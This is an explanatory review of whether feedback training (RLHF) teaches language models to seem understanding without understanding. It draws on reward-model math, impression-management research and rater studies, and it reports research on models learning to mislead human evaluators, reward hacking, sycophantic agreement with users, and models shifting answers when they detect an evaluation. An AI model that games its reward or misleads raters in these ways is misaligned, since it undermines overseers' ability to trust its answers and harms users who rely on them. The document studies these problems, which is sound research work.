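# Whether feedback training teaches models to seem understanding rather than to understand

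## What is the difference between seeming to understand and understanding?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The method suits tasks where nobody can write a rule for what makes an answer good. But people can judge only what an answer shows, and a confident explanation or a sentence of sympathy reads the same whether or not the model has got the matter right. Feedback training, meaning any training on such judgements, might therefore teach a model to appear to understand when it doesn't.

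Suppose a man with toothache has taken eight 500-milligram tablets of paracetamol (acetaminophen) since breakfast. Late that evening, frightened, he asks a chatbot whether he can take two more. One reply tells him that this sounds painful, that anyone would worry, and that two more before bed will be fine. Another tells him no, because eight such tablets is the most an adult should take in 24 hours, and adds that a pharmacist can suggest something else for the pain. The first reply gives the stronger display of understanding, a term that covers anything in a reply that leads a reader to think the model has grasped the problem or the person's feelings. The second shows more competence, which is how well a model does the task by a standard that does not depend on the reader's impression.

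### Grasping a problem and grasping a person

Researchers have no agreed definition of understanding (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) sorts the proposed definitions into two main families. On a model-based account, a system understands something if it has the right internal representation of it, while on an ability-based account, it does so if it performs well over the right range of cases.

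They illustrate this with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up stored measurements and gets 83% of the test questions right. The other computes the distance from Newton's laws and gets 76%, because its formula ignores air resistance. Judging by scores alone would credit the first program with deeper understanding, even though it has no answer for a time missing from its table and the second still has a good one. An ability-based account can tell the two apart as long as the test includes new cases.

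Experiments on feedback training mostly score what models do, so a definition based on ability fits them best. Under this definition, a model understands a problem if it can use the relevant information correctly across cases, including ones that differ from its training examples. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses a similar notion, "functional understanding", and distinguishes it from human-like experience. To understand the case of the man with toothache, a model must be able to add up the tablets and compare the total with the daily limit. It must also be able to get the answer right if he had written "four grams" or mentioned a cold remedy containing the same drug.

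Understanding a person is a different ability. Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding another person's thoughts, feelings or situation, from affective empathy, which is feeling with them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to testing, noting that a reply may identify a user's feelings correctly but convey no warmth, or sound warm and supportive while misreading the situation. Cognitive empathy is the kind that concerns understanding, and a system has it to the extent that it can work out what a person believes, feels and wants from what they write. The man's message suggests that he does not know the limit, that he is in pain, and perhaps that he fears he has already harmed himself. The plain reply is right about his dose but does not address that fear, so it gives little evidence either way about whether the model understands him.

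Tests of this second ability often come from research on children. In one classic task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child, or the model, must say what that person thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann recount how the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, often passed the original test and failed the altered one. Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the text stated that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. In those cases the model had lacked a fact about bags and may have tracked beliefs well enough, so a single failed test doesn't show which ability was missing.

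Authors also define the terms differently. *From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) defines affective empathy as responding fittingly to someone's state, without necessarily sharing the feeling. *SENSE-7* (2025), which classifies how users perceive empathy in an AI system, asks whether the user sees behaviour that shows a correct grasp of their feelings. A high score on that measure is evidence that the system appeared to the user to understand. To learn whether it understood correctly, a researcher needs the person's own account of what they felt, which is how psychologists measure empathic accuracy.

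None of this depends on consciousness. Chen and colleagues treat subjective experience as an optional further condition, most appealing in cases such as understanding someone's grief. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that language models did well on standard psychological tests of cognitive empathy but scored below people on affective empathy. A low affective score is not evidence about whether a model has read a situation correctly. A chatbot can be right or wrong about the dose for the man with toothache, and about what frightens him, whether or not it feels anything for him.

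### How feedback training works

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text. It can then continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022 for turning such a model into an assistant.

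The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward. The model imitates example answers, around 10,000 in the early version, and picks up the question-and-answer format and some of the writers' manner.

Next, developers collect comparisons. The model writes two or more replies to the same question, and a person picks the better one. InstructGPT's developers used about 33,000 questions for this step. From the choices they trained a reward model, which takes a question and a reply and returns a single number. The usual way to connect such numbers with people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, the probability that a person prefers A is

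P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Suppose 73 of 100 raters pick the warm reply to the man with toothache. The formula fits that result if the warm reply scores one point more than the plain one, since σ(1) is about 0.73.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

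−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two replies score equally, 0.31 when the chosen reply leads by one point, and 1.31 when the rejected reply leads by one point. It doesn't depend on why the rater preferred a reply, so a rater who liked the sympathy and a rater who believed the dose contribute the same data. The trained reward model then scores replies that no person has rated, so any pattern it has learned, such as scoring replies higher when they open with sympathy, can carry over to questions where sympathy is irrelevant.

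In the last step the language model writes replies to a further set of questions (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers hold the model close to its starting point with a penalty. The training aims to maximise

average reward − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's probabilities for its replies have moved from those of the starting model. The number β is the optimisation pressure. A larger β weakens the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so training pushes harder towards high reward. (Lambert, like much of the literature, uses β for the strength of the penalty, which is the inverse.) Without a penalty, training can lead a model to replies that score very well but are poor by any other measure.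 A recent amplification theorem gives the condition under which this training step strengthens a trait that raters favour.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the comparisons, widening the gap in probability between the chosen and rejected replies relative to the starting model.

Feedback can come from annotators or users. Companies hire annotators to compare answers, often to questions that somebody else asked. Users judge the answers to their own questions, for instance with a thumbs-up button in a chat product. The man with toothache knows how frightened he is, while an annotator has to guess. But he is poorly placed to check the dose, because he had to ask about it.

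A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the result without any such judgement, for instance by running unit tests on code or comparing a solution with a known answer. Developers now combine these rewards with feedback training. DeepSeek, for example, trained its reasoning model R1 for a long stage on problems with checkable answers, and ended with a stage that mixed such problems with reward models of general preference. A current chat model's accuracy and its sympathetic manner may therefore come from different parts of its training.

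Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style, though with some gain in capability, and rejects the view that it changes only the surface. The textbook's example is a person panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply and a warm one both advise some practice and rest, but the warm one adds that the panic is normal. Raters lose nothing by preferring the warm reply. In the toothache case, the warm reply contains an error, which a rater has to notice to choose well.

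### True quality, human judgement and learned reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards in feedback training that are easy to confuse. True quality is what the developers want, such as a correct answer. Human judgement is what people conclude when they evaluate an answer, usually alone and with limited time. The learned reward is the automatic score that imitates human judgement and drives the training. In the toothache case, the plain reply has the higher true quality. A rater who is in a hurry and does not know the limit may prefer the warm one, and a reward model trained on many such choices will score it higher.

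People overlook subtle errors, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that people approve flawed answers when they are assertive, flattering or long. A reward learned from human judgments has the same weaknesses. It also has errors of its own because, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the reward is a proxy estimated from a finite set of comparisons and then optimised as if it were the objective.

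In one of Wen and colleagues' experiments, the evaluators were students with programming experience, who tended to check a program with two or three simple tests. As a stand-in for their verdicts, the researchers hand-wrote a training reward for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). Actual correctness, meaning passing every test, correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. Training on such a reward therefore optimizes a model for something closer to approval than to correctness.

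How easily people can notice the problem depends on which gap a model exploits. If it exploits a quirk of the reward model that people do not share, its replies score well but look bad, and people can reject them. If it exploits a weakness that the reward model has copied from people, the score and the approval rise together, and nobody can see the problem from those two numbers alone. Both are reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Automatic checks do not fully solve this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that a reward for correct final answers ignores the reasoning that led to them, so a model can earn it with flawed reasoning. Still, checking the dose of a medicine against the known limit would catch the error that a sympathetic rater missed.

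### What training could do to display and competence

Suppose feedback training increases display without changing competence. The chatbot's replies about medicines sound more caring and assured, but it gets doses wrong as often as before. Training would then have taught the chatbot only to seem to understand. Users could still end up worse off, because they would be more likely to trust the wrong answers.

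Display might also rise while competence falls. A chatbot that has learned to reassure people might give a flat no less often, even to someone who needs one, like the man with toothache. In both this outcome and the previous one, display rises without competence, so the two are separable.

If approval and correctness both rise, the model has learned something real from feedback. Raters can often tell a right answer from a wrong one, and when they can, rewarding the answers they like also rewards correctness. But Wen and colleagues look for a rise in approval out of proportion to the rise in correctness, so a small gain in accuracy alongside a large gain in persuasiveness would not remove much of the worry.

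The remaining possibility is that the model has the competence but does not use or show it. The chatbot answers eight tablets when asked outright for the daily limit, yet it tells the frightened man to take two more. It would appear ignorant on a test that consisted only of frightened messages. Studies of models' internal activity suggest that such cases occur. Keller and Eisenmann describe work in which a simple classifier used the activity of a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, to tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. They infer that a wrong answer does not always mean the model was unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the information a classifier can read from a layer may play no part in producing the answer.

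Bollepally and colleagues looked for the same pattern with emotions. They gave a still smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, descriptions of situations associated with ten emotions, including anger, loneliness and gratitude. A classifier using the model's eleventh layer identified the emotion correctly 63.6% of the time, against 10% for guessing and 54.6% for a method that used only the words. When the model replied to people's messages, the trace of the user's emotion was weaker in the reply than in the message in 77% of cases, most of all for anger and fury. The model may register an emotion and then fail to respond to it, but the difference could equally be tact, since a good reply to a furious person does not sound furious. The experiment covers one finished model, so it cannot show what feedback training contributed.

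The claim that feedback training teaches models to seem understanding rather than to understand is about change, so testing it requires measuring both how understanding a model seems and how much it understands, before and after the training. A finished chatbot that soothes the man but gets his dose wrong is weak evidence by itself, because the model may have been just as wrong before the training. The right baseline is the model that has learned to imitate example answers but has not yet received any feedback, since imitation also changes how a model sounds. Wen and colleagues compare these two versions.

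People's ratings can measure how well a model seems to understand. Testing whether it does understand requires a separate standard, either an answer key for a problem or the person's own report for a feeling, and a test that the model was not optimised for. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) describe how benchmark scores and reward signals can improve while the abilities they are meant to measure remain uncertain. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that once a system has been optimised for a measure, a good result on that measure becomes poor evidence that the system understands.

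## What happens when people are rewarded for the impression they make?

Employers, students and patients also judge people on what they can see. An interviewer cannot watch an applicant do the job, and a student who rates a lecturer may not learn for years whether the course taught anything useful. Since the 1950s, social scientists have studied how people control the way they appear to others, deliberately or not, which is called impression management. Their theory suggests what a model might learn from feedback training, and their data show how far the ratings people receive differ from the results they achieve.

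### Performances, tactics and motives

In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1959) defines a performance as everything a person does on a given occasion that influences the others present. Such a performance need not be false. Goffman calls performers sincere if they believe in the impression they give and cynical if they do not. He regards a sincere performer with a convinced audience as the typical case. Cynical performers may mean well, like a doctor who gives a placebo because the patient badly wants a treatment.

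Performers keep up an impression in a front region and drop it in a back region, where the audience can't see them. At a hotel in Shetland that Goffman studied, guests in the dining room got middle-class service, while in the kitchen the staff dried wet socks on the kettle and reshaped half-used pats of butter to send out again. The managers wanted to keep the kitchen door closed, but the maids wanted it open because they had trays to carry.

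Audiences rely on impressions because they usually have to respond before they can know the facts. They give someone money or trust and find out later what they got for it. Goffman points out that a person can produce the signs of a quality without having it.

Trying to make a good impression can also get in the way of the work. A baseball umpire who wants to look certain has to call a play at once, so he gives up the moment of thought that might have made him certain. Goffman borrows Sartre's example of a pupil who tries so hard to look attentive that he stops hearing the teacher. Good work can also go unnoticed. Patients on a surgical ward see a nurse change bandages and respect her for it. On a medical ward, a nurse may chat at a bedside while she checks the patient's breathing and skin colour, and the man in the next bed thinks she is just visiting.

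In 1982 the psychologists Edward Jones and Thane Pittman classified the ways people try to shape how others see them as ingratiation (to be liked), self-promotion (to seem competent), exemplification (to seem morally admirable), intimidation (to seem dangerous) and supplication (to seem in need of help). According to the reference publisher EBSCO, people ingratiate themselves by doing favours, paying compliments and mentioning points of agreement, and promote themselves by talking about their achievements or arranging to show their skills in public. In the warm reply to the man with toothache, the sympathy resembles ingratiation and the assurance about the dose resembles self-promotion.

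Leary and Kowalski (1990), in *Impression Management*, separate the motive to make an impression from the choice of which impression to make. The motive grows when the impression affects something a person wants, when they want it badly, and when others see them differently from how they would like. The choice depends on how they see themselves, who they would like or hate to be, their role, what the audience values, and how the audience sees them now or may see them later. For example, a job applicant is more motivated to make an impression when the job is more appealing, but the references the interviewer has limit what the applicant can claim.

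This account doesn't require people to lie. They often choose which true things to present, and it can take effort to make others see you accurately. Leary and Kowalski cite a study in which people who wanted to impress someone with different values preferred omitting facts to stating false ones. The account doesn't require intention either. An employee walking into the boss's office may tuck in a shirt and smile without noticing. Goffman goes further and allows that the traditions of a role can lead someone to give a well-designed impression without being consciously or unconsciously disposed to create it.

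### Ratings and results in people

In both job interviews and annotator feedback, a near-stranger passes judgement after a short encounter. *What You See May Not Be What You Get* (Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi, 2009), a meta-analysis, found that applicants' use of impression-management tactics correlated at 0.47 with their interview ratings but at only 0.15 with ratings of their job performance. Squaring these correlations shows that the tactics were associated with about 22% of the variation in interview ratings and 2% of the variation in performance ratings. Self-presentation affected interviewers about as much in real interviews as in laboratories, so artificial settings do not explain the result.

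Interviewers also respond to other things, so these figures do not prove that they hire the wrong people. Buehl, Melchers and colleagues (2018) point out that the abilities a person needs to fake well in an interview may also help on the job, so faking could make interviews better at predicting performance. Melchers, Ingold and colleagues say there is limited evidence on whether self-presentation harms those predictions. When supervisors rate job performance, their ratings also reflect their impressions of the employee.

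Teaching offers a better test, because exams can measure learning separately from how students rate the teacher. In 1973 Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly published *The Doctor Fox Lecture*. An actor, introduced as Dr Myron L. Fox, an authority on mathematics and human behaviour, lectured to educators and mental-health professionals on game theory in medical education. As coached, he filled the lecture with double talk, invented words, contradictions and plenty of humour. The 55 people who saw him, live or on film, gave mostly favourable ratings.

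The experiment had no genuine lecture for comparison and no test of learning, so it shows only that a lecture can earn good ratings with very little content. In later experiments, researchers varied delivery and content separately and then tested the students. Abrami, Leventhal and Perry pooled these experiments in *Educational Seduction* (1982) and found that expressive delivery had a large effect on ratings and a small one on test scores, while content had a large effect on test scores and a small one on ratings.

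For ordinary courses, researchers compare sections with different teachers but the same exam, and ask whether the students of higher-rated teachers score better. A 1981 review by Peter Cohen found an average correlation of 0.43, which defenders of student ratings often cited. In *Meta-analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness* (2017), Uttl, White and Gonzalez re-examined the data and found that the large correlations came from small studies. Larger studies showed little or no correlation, and their updated analysis of all the studies found no significant relationship.

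A shared exam doesn't measure everything good teachers give their students, such as an interest in the subject, and students who choose their own sections may differ before the course begins. Even taken at face value, a correlation near zero means that ratings are a poor guide to how much students learn, not that popular teachers teach worse.

One medical study does point to harm, though its evidence is weaker. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey in which 51,946 American adults rated their health care and how well their doctors communicated. The most satisfied quarter spent 8.8% more on care than the least satisfied quarter. Among the 36,428 people whose survival the researchers could track, the most satisfied quarter also had a 26% higher risk of dying during the follow-up, after adjusting for health and other differences.

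Perhaps doctors who aim to please give patients tests and drugs the patients ask for but do not need. Or perhaps people in frail health see their doctors more, come to value them, and die sooner for reasons the adjustments missed. A 2013 review of 55 studies by Doyle, Lennon and Bell found that better patient experience was mostly associated with safer and more effective care, so patients' judgements carry information about quality.

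The interview and lecture studies support the claim that presentation affects ratings more than it affects results. But none of this research tested the step that corresponds to feedback training, which would mean rewarding people for their ratings and then checking whether their work got better or worse.

### The rater as audience

In feedback training, the reply is like a performance for an audience of raters. The reward takes the place of a motive, so the model doesn't need to want to be liked. This is close to Goffman's case of a well-designed impression that nobody intended. In terms of Leary and Kowalski's account, the raters' preferences correspond to the audience's values, and optimisation pressure (β) corresponds roughly to how much a person values the goal.

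If the comparison holds, models should learn to seem more competent than they are mainly where raters cannot check the answer. Training should give little reward for care that doesn't show in the reply, like the nurse's observations at the bedside. Where raters can check, training may reward a model for choosing honestly what to present and teach it to show what it knows.

But people have restraints that training may lack. Leary and Kowalski observe that people hesitate to claim what they cannot back up, because they might get caught and because most have learned that lying is wrong. An annotator who prefers the reassuring answer about paracetamol moves on to the next pair and never hears what happened to the man, so training does not penalize the error.

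Face to face, audiences can also compare what people say with how they behave. Goffman describes a Shetland woman who smiled politely when a visitor praised her cooking, but also watched how eagerly he ate. He thinks observers usually keep this advantage because people control their words better than the rest of their behaviour. In a written reply, the same reward can shape everything the rater sees, from the facts to the signs of hesitation. A classifier that reads a model's internal activity, like the one Keller and Eisenmann describe, might restore some of the advantage, but raters do not have one.

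People also often make a bad impression without realising it, for instance by coming across as braggarts. Steinmetz, Sezer and Sedikides review evidence of this and attribute it to a failure to take the other person's perspective. Training does not require a model to take the rater's perspective, because replies that put raters off score badly and become rarer. A model may therefore end up pleasing its audience more reliably than a person would.

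Other parts of the theory may not apply to models at all. The umpire and the attentive pupil sacrifice substance because they run short of time or attention. A chatbot can add a sympathetic sentence without obviously putting less effort into the dose, so only experiments can show whether warmth makes it less accurate. A model also has no back region where it stops performing once the raters have gone. Its trained habits apply to every later user. Leary and Kowalski describe something similar in people, whose public manners can become so habitual that they persist in private.

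### Answers on a personality test

Models can nevertheless change their answers when a prompt contains signs of an evaluation. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) describes a study in which Aadesh Salecha, Johannes Eichstaedt and colleagues gave several models a 100-question survey of the "big five" personality traits. In one version they asked one question at a time and cleared the model's memory after each. In others they asked 20 questions at a time, or all 100. When the models got 20 or more questions at once, their answers shifted towards traits people find admirable, becoming more extroverted, agreeable and conscientious, and less neurotic.

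The shift emerged after about five questions, or from the start if the researchers told the model it was taking a personality test. Salecha compares it to talking with an average person who, five questions later, is in the 90th percentile for extroversion. Shuffling and rewording the questions did not reduce the shift. Reversing them, so that a high score meant a less desirable trait, weakened it but did not remove it. A tendency to agree with any statement may explain part of the shift, but not all of it.

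Eichstaedt suspects that the models learned this behaviour from human text and that feedback training then reinforced it. A survey of models that have already been trained cannot separate the two influences. It also cannot measure competence, because a personality survey has no correct answers, and a model's answer to a question asked alone does not reveal its true personality any more than its answer to the twentieth question in a series. The study does show that a model's description of itself can depend heavily on the kind of situation the prompt suggests.

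### Weighing truth against kindness

*Polite Speech Emerges from Competing Social Goals*, a cognitive science paper by Yoon and colleagues (2020), presents a model that makes the trade-off between truth and approval precise enough to measure. Suppose a friend asks how you liked a cake that deserves one star out of five. You can call it terrible, bad, good or amazing, or use a negation such as "not amazing".

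The simplest speaker in the model imagines a listener who takes words literally. When the true rating is s, the value of saying u is

φ × log P(s | u) + (1 − φ) × E[V | u].

P(s | u) is the probability the listener assigns to the true rating after hearing u. E[V | u] measures how pleased the listener will be by the number of stars they will infer on average. The weight φ runs from 0, for a speaker who cares only about pleasing, to 1, for a speaker who cares only about informing. The speaker chooses each utterance with a probability proportional to exp(α × value), so a speaker with a larger α picks the highest-value utterance more consistently.

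To see how this works, suppose "terrible" leads your friend to put 80% on one star and 20% on two. "Not amazing" leads them to put 25% on each rating from one to four stars. "Good" leaves only 1% on one star and gives an average of 4.1. The values are then:

| Answer | φ = 0.9 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | −0.08 | 0.49 | 1.06 |
| "Not amazing" | −1.00 | 0.56 | 2.11 |
| "Good" | −3.73 | −0.25 | 3.23 |

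A speaker who mainly wants to inform does best by saying "terrible", and one who mainly wants to please does best with a white lie. A speaker who weighs the two goals equally does best with the hedge, by a small margin.

The full model adds a listener who knows that speakers make such trade-offs and tries to work out both the true rating and the speaker's φ. It also adds a more sophisticated speaker who anticipates this listener and values an utterance at

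ω(inf) × log P(s | u) + ω(soc) × E[V | u] + ω(pre) × log P(φ | u).

The listener who looks beyond the literal meaning of the words assigns these probabilities. The last term represents impression management. It favours utterances that make the speaker appear to balance honesty and kindness in the proportion φ, whatever weights ω(inf) and ω(soc) the speaker actually uses.

In the original experiment, people chose their words to be informative, kind or both. Those with both goals tended to describe poor work indirectly, with phrases like "not amazing". Their fitted φ was 0.36, compared with 0.49 for those aiming only to inform. The weight on appearances, ω(pre), was substantial in every group, from 0.44 for those aiming to be kind to 0.62 for those aiming to inform.

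Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, fitted the same equations to language models at successive points in feedback training. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and two sets of comparisons. HH-RLHF contains human judgements focused on helpfulness and harmlessness, and UltraFeedback contains synthetic judgements on a wider range of instructions. They trained each model on each set twice, once with DPO and once with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model. Each of the eight runs began with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies.

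The weights moved most in the first quarter of feedback training. Models trained on HH-RLHF ended with more weight on kindness, and those trained on UltraFeedback with more weight on information, so the preferences in the data did carry over. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the data or the algorithm. With both datasets and both algorithms, Qwen put more weight on information and less on appearances than Llama. With DPO, Qwen's φ rose almost to 1 on either dataset, while Llama stayed more balanced. PPO brought φ to about 0.7 in all four runs.

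The experiment may understate the influence of feedback, because both models had already gone through their developers' instruction training, each run went through the comparisons only once, and the reward model for PPO had already learned from parts of both datasets. The fitted weights also measure candour rather than competence. The prompt tells the model how many stars the cake deserves, so a high informational weight means the model reports that rating, which it could do without being able to judge a cake.

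Murthy and colleagues suggest that a sycophantic model would project kindness and put a high weight on appearances, but little on truth or actual kindness. They found no strong example of this pattern in either the training runs or a set of commercial models from 2024 and 2025. Commercial models with extended reasoning had a φ about 0.2 higher than those without, though the models also differed in other ways.

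A second comparison suggests that models learn much of the human pattern before feedback training. Zhao (2026), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave Yoon and colleagues' scenarios to models with and without instruction training and correlated their choices with people's. The correlation was 0.66 for Llama-3.1-70B when it had learned only to predict text, and 0.73 with instruction training. The same two correlations for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B were 0.11 and 0.17, so size made far more difference than instruction training did.

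When a scenario gave no goal, GPT-4o's choices correlated at 0.99 with those it made when the goal was to be informative, but at only 0.31 with those it made when the goal was to make the other person feel good. This is some evidence against the idea that feedback-trained models simply learn to please, although choosing among eight phrases is very different from ordinary conversation.

Zhao then let people and models write their answers freely, and human judges preferred the models' answers. But the models relied heavily on hedging and indirectness even when the news was good, while people more often gave compliments or showed interest. Zhao warns that a reader could mistake the hedging for a poor opinion of the work. Someone who baked a good cake could then conclude from the more polite answer that it was bad.

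## Do the people who rate answers reward the look of understanding?

Raters may choose a wrong answer because they miss the error, or because they like the answer enough to forgive it. The comparison data look the same in both cases. More time and better tools help raters catch errors, but do little to stop them from preferring answers that agree with them.

### Errors that raters miss

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, compared programmers' opinions of ChatGPT's answers with the answers' correctness, which they checked separately. They gave the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Checking by hand, they found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. They then asked 12 programmers to compare some of ChatGPT's answers with human ones.

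The programmers could run the code and look things up, and all of them tested part of at least one answer, but they still failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had made them believe it. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors, but with only 12 participants, they could have missed one.

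Even so, the programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time, and 10 of the 12 named correctness as the main reason for their choices. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. That figure also depends on how many of ChatGPT's answers were wrong to begin with, so it doesn't mean that the programmers favored wrong answers.

Human and ChatGPT answers differ in many ways at once, so this comparison can't show which of them hid the errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied one of them on purpose. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and added hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive. Crowd workers (people hired online for small tasks) marked the errors in each answer. The researchers also checked a subset of 300 themselves, to estimate how many errors there really were.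 Leaving out answers in which the model refused the task, the shares with a factual error were:

| Hidden instruction | Found by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, while the crowd workers found the fewest there. The crowd workers were asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they still missed many errors. The researchers' percentages are rough because the subset had only about 60 answers for each instruction they tried, and they concede that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. Still, the gap between the two groups' results is too wide for these limitations to explain easily.

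A rater's general impression of an answer can also affect how they judge its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a reply that the model had written to a different question. Workers rightly called these replies irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though answering the wrong question does not make a statement false.

When a separate group rated overall quality, their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Assertiveness may raise the ratings, or good answers may come across as assertive. In another analysis of 900 answers, researchers estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Other crowd workers had labeled the errors, so the analysis provides little evidence about errors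 that nobody noticed.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones when they have little to go on except the wording. The 301 participants saw answers to exam-style or trivia questions from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

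The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50% and perfect judgement 100%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers, which participants could not see, scored 75% to 78%. The models therefore had information about their own reliability that was missing from their explanations.

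Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% when the model gave only an answer and its level of confidence, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers, and the researchers asked those given trivia questions not to look anything up. These participants were more like hurried annotators with an unfamiliar question than like the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study. All these experiments also used models that are now old. More accurate models leave raters fewer errors to miss, but the remaining errors may be hard to catch.

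### The style of a better model

If raters judge answers by style, a model could improve its ratings by copying the style of a stronger one. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations users had shared online. They used supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment tests the raters, not feedback training.

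About 70 crowd workers compared answers from models trained to imitate ChatGPT with ChatGPT's own answers on 255 new prompts. They rated around 70% of the imitations as equal or better. Yet on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the largest model's score fell from 20 before the training to 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The models had learned ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. GPT-4 found an authoritative tone in 57% of answers before the training and 98% after it, the same share as for ChatGPT. When asked to compare two machine-learning algorithms, the best imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong.

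The original models often failed to follow instructions, and the training taught them to stay on task, so the raters were responding partly to a real improvement. The factual test also used different questions from those the crowd workers judged, and the researchers had removed coding prompts because crowd workers could not reliably review them. The experiment therefore shows that the models came to seem more competent while their factual accuracy fell, but it doesn't show that raters overlooked that loss.

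Imitation also does not always reduce accuracy. When the researchers trained the same model on about 6,000 short factual questions and answers like those in the test, its score rose from 20 to 27. The broad collection of conversations had taught the model to sound like ChatGPT on many subjects without giving it ChatGPT's knowledge of them.

### Citations that do not support the claim

A citation should make an answer easier to check, but it also makes the answer look checked even if nobody opens the link. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this using a public website where people put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search and voted for the answer they preferred. In seven weeks, the researchers gathered more than 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes.

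For about 800 of these conversations, researchers used a language model to compare each cited page with the claim attached to it. They then added the numbers of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how each was related to people's votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two answers are otherwise equal, the one with a one-unit lead in supporting citations on the study's standardised scale has a 57.2% chance of winning, compared with 56.7% for the same lead in irrelevant citations. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

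Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. An answer with many irrelevant citations may have other merits that the formula leaves out. But if users had checked the links and cared about what they found, the two coefficients should have been further apart. Answer length had a coefficient of 0.33, slightly larger than either. The length coefficient was less than half as large for simple factual questions, so people did not always want length for its own sake.

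These voters had asked the questions themselves, so their votes are user feedback. They knew what they wanted from an answer, but they still did not favour citations that supported its claims.

### Agreement with the user

In the toothache example, the warm reply also gives the man the answer he hopes for. The best-known evidence that raters reward this comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, the collection of human comparisons that Murthy and colleagues later used, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including which reply was more truthful, assertive or empathetic, and which agreed more with the user's beliefs.

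They then fitted the annotators' choices with

P(A over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Here φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. α is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference in score split by feature. It predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, almost as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

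No single feature changed a reply's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the strongest effects, though assertiveness had a stronger one in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised the probability, but GPT-4 labeled which reply was more truthful, so a convincing falsehood could have counted as truth.

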